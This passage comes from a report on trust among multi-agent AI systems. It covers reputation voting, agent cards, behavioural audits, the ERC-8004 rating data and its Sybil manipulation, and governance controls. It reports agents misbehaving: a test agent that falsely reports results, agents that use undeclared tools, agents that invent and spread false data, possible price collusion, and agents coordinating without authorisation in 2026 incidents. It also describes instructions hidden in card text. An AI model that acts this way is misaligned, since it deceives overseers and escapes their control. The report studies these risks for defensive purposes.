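The protocol weights each agent's vote in proportion to its reputation, which rises when the agent votes with the final decision and falls when it votes against it. Suppose an honest agent and a member of a dishonest coalition both have 8 successes and 2 failures, for a beta score of 0.75. If the coalition outvotes the honest agent five times, the honest agent's score falls to 9/17, or 0.53, while the coalition member's rises to 14/17, or 0.82. This makes the next vote easier for the coalition to win. Johnson adds rewards for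 agents whose challenges later succeed, but those rewards don't help if the coalition also controls the reviews of those challenges.

Johnson tested the voting rules in a simulation with 100 agents of seven behaviour types. Precision, the share of accepted entries that deserved acceptance, was 82.6% under moderately difficult conditions, compared with 79.1% for a simple majority vote. Under harsher conditions, the figures were 80.7% and 74.0%. Keeping votes secret until voting closed contributed the most, 8.2 to 8.6 percentage points. This agrees with the experiments on herding, in which agents copied popular choices. The simulation never used the graduated penalties, so there is no evidence yet that they work better than immediate expulsion.

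### What simulated communities leave out

The town and the lake each had a fixed list of members. In an open network, a coalition can add members by creating new identities. If 33 of 100 agents are dishonest, creating 34 more identities would give them 67 of 134 places, or half, and control of half the juries. Johnson tries to prevent this by barring newcomers from reviewing until they have built a record, but a patient attacker can build records for its fake agents too.

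The attackers in these simulations also had limited options. In the town, agents could only use the tools the researchers gave them, so they couldn't attack the software that enforced the rules. Hyland-Wood and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test the security of that software, and they note that the crimes, such as punching a neighbour, were moves in a game. A model's behaviour in the town may not predict whether it would sabotage a real company or do damage when a real task rewards it.

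Each run in the town lasted only two or three simulated days, which left little time for agents to build reputations or organise against an offender. One agent also committed most of the crimes. Punishment might work better in a community where many agents offend occasionally and respond to incentives.

Deciding what to forbid was also unusually easy. The town's software blocked four of 39 tools because nobody needed them for honest work, and the researchers didn't measure whether the restrictions made agents less useful. The deployment agent in the release example uses the same tool to ship working and broken versions, so banning it would stop all releases. A rule for that agent has to depend on evidence about each version.

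Harmful messages are even harder to block. Hyland-Wood and colleagues point out that their rules can block an action but can't detect whether a permitted message misleads its readers. The test agent's false report is such a message, so a deployment rule should rely on the test program's record instead.

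## Evidence from deployed systems

In the simulated communities, the researchers could see everything the agents did. In working systems, agents from different companies already pass each other tasks, and an agent often knows little about another beyond what its owner has published. Hu and Rong (2025), in *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, sort the possible grounds for trusting an unfamiliar agent into six kinds:

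| Ground for trust | What it consists of | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The agent's own description of what it can do | Nobody has checked it |
| Brief | A signed credential, for example from an auditor | It may be out of date, or the issuer may be careless |
| Proof | Cryptographic evidence that a computation ran as specified | It is expensive, and the specification may be wrong |
| Stake | A deposit that the agent's owner loses if the agent cheats | Someone has to detect the cheating |
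| Reputation | Ratings from past clients | Clients can be fake, and agents can change names |
| Constraint | Technical limits on what the agent can do | Tight limits make the agent less useful |

Most of the public evidence from working systems concerns claims and reputation.

### Agent cards

Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, is an open standard for passing work between agents from different companies. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), more than 150 organisations back it. Huawei, for example, uses it to connect the assistant on its phones to agents inside other companies' apps.

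Each agent publishes an agent card, a short file at a standard web address. specification.website's *A2A agent cards* lists what a card must contain: the agent's name, description and version, the addresses where other programs can reach it, its technical features, the kinds of input and output it handles, and its skills. Each skill has a name, a description and tags. The security agent in the release example might list "payment security review" with the tags "code" and "payments". Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, agents can work together without sharing their internal thoughts, plans or tools.

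A card therefore has the same weakness as a bid in Smith's contract net, because the agent describes itself. A2A also doesn't define what any skill means, so developers have to match tasks to agents with their own rules or a language model's judgement, as Ghumare (2026) points out in *A2A v1.0*. Lane (2026), who describes building a public directory of cards, reports in *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A* that most published cards don't follow the standard.

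### What a signature on a card proves

A client fetches the card before it has any reason to trust the agent. As AG2's *Card Signing* explains, an attacker who changes the card on the way can redirect tasks to another server or remove a login requirement. A signature protects against this as follows:

1. The publisher converts the card to a fixed format, so that the same card always produces exactly the same text.
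2. It signs the text with its private key and adds the signature to the card.
3. The client converts the card it received to the same format and checks the signature with the publisher's public key. If anyone has changed the address or another field, the check fails.

The signature proves that the key's holder approved this exact card. It doesn't prove who the holder is, because an impostor can sign a false card with its own key. The Agentic AI Foundation describes signed cards as a way to verify identity, but Ghumare more carefully says that the client has to decide separately whether it trusts the organisation behind the key.

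A valid signature also doesn't show that the agent has the skills listed on its card. A signed card can still be unsafe to read, because a dishonest publisher can hide instructions in the descriptions that the client's model reads. Signing cards and checking signatures are both optional.

A2A has a stricter rule for permissions. If an agent needs a password or a person's approval partway through a task, it pauses the task and asks, and the request can pass up the chain of agents to whoever can grant it. Pausing doesn't authorise anything, and the agent can't assume that the permission it gets covers later steps. Ghumare recommends sending passwords directly to the agent that needs them, because otherwise every agent in the chain could read them.

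### Testing agents against their cards

Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) describes AgentTrust, an open-source tool from the software company that tests whether an agent does what its card declares. Suppose a card offers only current weather conditions. AgentTrust generates three kinds of request:

- Some fall within the declared skill, such as a question about the weather in Paris.
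- Some fall clearly outside it, such as a request to schedule a meeting.
- Some are near misses. How much snow Boston got last winter is a question about weather, but not about current conditions.

In AgentTrust, a language model scores each answer from 0 to 1 for how well the agent kept to its declared skills. If AgentTrust can also see which tools the agent used, it halves the score when the agent uses a declared tool for a request it should have refused. It sets the score to zero when the agent answers a question about the weather from memory instead of looking it up. A single use of an undeclared tool reduces the agent's overall score to zero, regardless of its other results.

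Red Hat describes three patterns of violation. In one, the weather agent responds to a question about hiking trails near Denver by looking up the weather and recommending trails as well. In another, the agent politely refuses a request, but only after using undeclared tools. In the third, it answers a question about today's weather in Tokyo with general facts about the climate. Violations were most common on near misses. Red Hat doesn't report how many agents it tested or how often they failed, so its examples don't show how common these violations are.

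The polite refusal is the most worrying of these patterns because the answer looks perfect and only the record of tool use reveals the problem. A company will rarely have that record for another company's agent, so AgentTrust works best inside one organisation, where a coordinator also has other ways to check.

AgentTrust also tests whether an agent stays within its role, not whether its work is correct. The test agent in the release example would probably pass, because it runs the tests, as declared in its card, and uses the right tool, even though it then misreports the result. Red Hat acknowledges that the model that scores the answers may share the agent's weaknesses, that the tests cover only single exchanges, and that an agent with dozens of tools may have legitimate ones that the test questions never use.

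### A public register of agents

A company can test an agent it is considering, but it may also want to know how the agent has treated other clients. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, propose three registries on a blockchain, a shared public record that no single operator controls:

- The identity registry gives each agent a permanent number and links it to a description of the agent.
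- The reputation registry records feedback from clients.
- The validation registry records independent checks of an agent's work. For example, a validator might rerun a job and lose a deposit if its verdict is wrong.

A later version of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* warns that registration can't guarantee that an agent's advertised capabilities work or are harmless. The standard's other two registries are supposed to provide evidence of both.

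Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating on three blockchains from the launch in early 2026 to 13 May. They found no validation registry in use on the main networks, so clients had to rely on the ratings alone.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file listing a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
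| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Agents with at least one rating | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Ratings with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as probable fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Across the three networks, only about 12,000 of 173,000 registered agents (7%) had a valid file that listed a service. Some of those services may not work, so the number of working agents may be even lower. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites a separate study that similarly found that many agents register but few do much.

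Some of the empty entries may be legitimate, because an owner can reserve an identity before the agent is ready. The top 1% of wallets on Ethereum owned 58.5% of the agents, but large holdings can also be legitimate, because some wallets belong to platforms that register agents for their users. One account on Base received 6,975 identities and transferred all but 66 of them to separate addresses.

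*Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) describes two ways registration totals become inflated. In one, many wallets register one agent each, probably to collect free tokens. In the other, a few wallets register dozens each. A limit on registrations per wallet would stop only the second.

### Who rates whom

A small group of reviewers wrote most of the ratings. On BNB Smart Chain, 76 reviewers wrote an average of 387 each. On Base, one reviewer rated the same agent 1,181 times.

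Many of the rated agents don't seem to offer a service. When Xiong and colleagues checked, 28,592 agents on Base had ratings, but only about 7,600 agents had a valid file listing a service, so at least 20,000 rated agents had no such file.

Almost no ratings came with evidence that the reviewer had used the agent. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever sent the type of digital-dollar payment that agents commonly use. The others may have paid another way or used a free service, so their ratings aren't necessarily false, but a coordinator can't confirm them.

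The numbers are not on a common scale either. Clients can record star ratings, response times or an agent's revenue in dollars in the same field. Even under the label "review", some clients use a scale of 0 to 5 and others a scale of 0 to 100. An agent rated 5 out of 5 by one client and 90 out of 100 by another would average 47.5.

### How cheaply a rating can be changed

The registry's built-in summary is a plain average, and a rating can be almost any number, positive or negative. To move an agent with *n* ratings and an average of *m* to a target *τ*, an attacker needs one rating of

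(*n* + 1)*τ* − *nm*.

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would bring its average down to 0.

Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would stop this attack, but an attacker could still raise an agent's average by submitting repeated high ratings. An agent with four ratings averaging 80 could reach 90 with four more ratings of 100. For the typical agent in the data, one rating of 100 was enough. The median cost was 5.5 cents on Ethereum and about a quarter of a cent on Base.

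Xiong and colleagues recommend replacing the average with a median or a trimmed average. One extreme rating would move a median much less, but agents on Base had only about four ratings each. Five fake ratings would outnumber those and cost about 1.4 cents in total. A median therefore helps only if there is also a limit on how many ratings one person can submit.

### Signs of manipulation

The registry stops an agent's owner from rating it, but the owner can open another wallet and rate the agent from there. Xiong and colleagues looked for such Sybil attacks by tracing each reviewer's wallet to the wallet that first funded it and flagging reviewers with a common source. Some of the largest groups rated many agents in turn, with similar scores and the same labels, which suggests automation.

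Some reviewers flagged for sharing a source of money may be honest, since unrelated people may get their first funds from the same exchange or platform. The purpose of the flagged ratings isn't always clear. Among agents that also had other ratings, flagged ratings raised the typical score by 11 points on Ethereum, lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain and barely changed it on Base. Xiong and colleagues didn't establish whether anyone lost money by relying on the scores.

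An earlier draft of ERC-8004 had two safeguards that the deployed version lacks. It limited scores to between 0 and 100, and it required clients to have the agent's signed permission to leave a rating. These rules would have prevented the rating of −155,000. They wouldn't have stopped fake clients, because an agent's dishonest owner could give those clients permission.

Xiong and colleagues also propose that every rating refer to a real payment or a confirmed task. This would help, but an attacker who controls both the agent and the client can pay itself and lose only the transaction fee. They therefore want to make scores more expensive to influence as the value at stake rises, and to limit the combined influence of wallets funded from the same source.

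ERC-8004 warns that a plain average of ratings is open to Sybil attacks. The final score is meant to come from other services that filter the ratings. A coordinator could count only ratings from reviewers it already trusts, but it would then have very few.

### A proposal for delegation records

In *Agent Quality Graph (AQG)*, Hori (2026) proposes basing reputation on records of delegated work. The document is an internet draft, a working paper that an individual submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. It is not itself a standard. Hori published it in May 2026, with a stated expiry date of 2 November 2026.

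Each record lists the delegating agent, the agent that did the task, the kind of task, the time and the outcome. The delegating agent should sign the record. The system adds up the records between each pair of agents, counting a success as 1, a partial success as 0.5, a timeout as −0.2 and a failure as −0.5. A record's weight halves every 90 days. A version of PageRank, Google's formula for ranking web pages, turns the totals into scores. As in EigenTrust, work for a highly ranked agent counts for more.

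The numbers need adjusting because a busy agent that fails half the time can outweigh a reliable one with less work. An agent with 50 recent successes and 50 failures gets a total of 50 − 25 = 25, while one with 20 successes and no failures gets 20. An agent's total becomes negative only if it fails more than twice as often as it succeeds.

In the draft's sample record, the delegating agent also judges the outcome. In the release example, unless the coordinator had rerun the tests, it would record the test agent's false report as a success. Hori gives more weight to records that both agents sign, but the test agent would have no reason to refuse to sign this one.

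The draft includes defences against fake agents. Newcomers have no score until established agents give them work, and the system discounts groups whose members work only for one another and never report a failure. A group could get around the second rule by reporting a few failures. Hori reports no tests of these defences.

### Combining the grounds for trust

Hu and Rong conclude that none of their six grounds for trust is enough by itself. They recommend requiring stronger evidence as the possible harm increases, in four tiers:

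| Tier | Kind of task | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reading public information or drafting text | The agent's card, any credentials and read-only access |
| T1 | Small changes or payments that someone can reverse | Signed requests, narrow permissions, secure logs and a small deposit |
| T2 | Actions with serious consequences | Proofs or agreement among several validators, short-lived permissions, and a deposit or insurance to cover the worst loss |
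| T3 | Work where lives or critical systems are at risk | All of the above, human oversight and limits that nobody can override |

In the release example, updating the documentation would fall under T1 and deploying the payments program under T2. A good reputation could help an agent get chosen for a T2 task, but it couldn't replace the proof.

Hu and Rong compared the designs without running experiments. They wrote before the ERC-8004 registries went live, and the fake ratings found since support their warning about reputation. Their T2 requirements are harder to meet, because the registry meant to hold proofs and independent checks wasn't in use by May 2026.

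Yao, Yao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trustworthy Agent Network* that developers can't fully secure a network of agents by adding safeguards to existing protocols. They say most of those protocols were designed for individual agents, while many failures arise from how agents combine. They want trust built into the framework that coordinates the agents from the start. Their vision paper presents a conceptual framework without test results.

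The ratings in ERC-8004 support this argument. The registry is an addition to protocols such as A2A, and linking a rating to a task is optional, so hardly anyone does it. Fake reviews would be harder to produce if a framework issued a signed receipt for every completed task and accepted ratings only with a receipt.

However, adding checks to an existing protocol can work. A2A gained signed cards after its launch, and AgentTrust can test agents without any change to the protocol. Changing the protocol itself is also slow. Version 1.0 of A2A broke software written for the previous version, and Ghumare notes that the official JavaScript tools took four months to support it. A company building its own system can include these checks from the start, but agents that already work across many companies will probably need them added later, and the added checks will do little good if they stay optional.

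### Who can apply which controls

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, examine what happens when agents belong to different organisations. They wrote the report at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, for the Australian government. Its main message is that the available controls, and who can apply them, depend on how much governance the agents' owners share. The table gives examples from a summary by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, also titled *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026):

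| Setting | Examples of controls | Who can apply them |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation runs every agent | Fixed formats for passing on work, a mix of models, an agent that keeps the others on task, saved states to go back to | That organisation |
| Several organisations share a system and its rules | Monitoring across all agents, tests of whether agents behave differently when told nobody is watching, automatic halts | The organisations together, through their agreement and shared systems |
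| Open network, an organisation's own agents | Narrow goals and limits on tools and permissions | Each organisation |
| Open network, everyone else's agents | One basic identity per person, links between agents with the same owner, detection of groups of fakes | Whoever runs the shared identity and reputation systems |

Agents can mislead each other even when they all belong to one organisation. In one public experiment, an agent invented a contact list and asked another agent to use it. The second agent created an empty file with a name that implied it should hold 93 contacts. The other agents took the file as evidence that the list had existed and become corrupted, and they all tried to recover it, although people repeatedly told them there had never been a list. Returning to a saved state would have removed the false belief. A fixed format might not have helped, because the problem was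 how the agents explained the empty file. A mix of models might have made the same mistake.

When agents belong to competing companies, some problems are visible only to someone who can see all the agents. Suppose two shops' pricing agents learn to match each other's increases. Each company's records show ordinary price changes, and the pattern appears only when someone compares both sets of records. Neither company can do this unless the other shares its data.

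In an open network, a company can still restrict its own agents, but it can't stop a stranger from creating a hundred identities. According to the department, the identity and reputation systems that could prevent this are not yet widely established. ERC-8004 is an early attempt at such a system, but it lacks the controls in the last row of the table.

Reid and colleagues draw their framework from existing research. They identify risks that no existing organisation can control, but they make no policy recommendations and leave governments to decide whether to step in.

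### Incidents in 2026

In two incidents that became public in 2026, groups of AI agents coordinated without authorisation. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes agents in one incident citing their peers' conduct as a reason to continue. No public evidence shows that any of the agents reported what was happening.

These reports can't show that the peers caused the misconduct. Anderson points out that the agents were probably already misbehaving when they came across their peers, so they may have been looking for a justification. The lack of evidence that any agent objected is also hard to interpret, because many details remain unpublished and the reports don't show what the same agents would have done with a clear way to raise an alarm.

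Incident reports also cannot show how often such incidents happen. The public learns only about cases that someone noticed and chose to disclose. If companies detected half of all incidents and published a fifth of those, five public cases would mean about 50 in total, but nobody knows the real fractions. Calculating a rate would also require knowing how often agents worked together without incident, which companies rarely publish.
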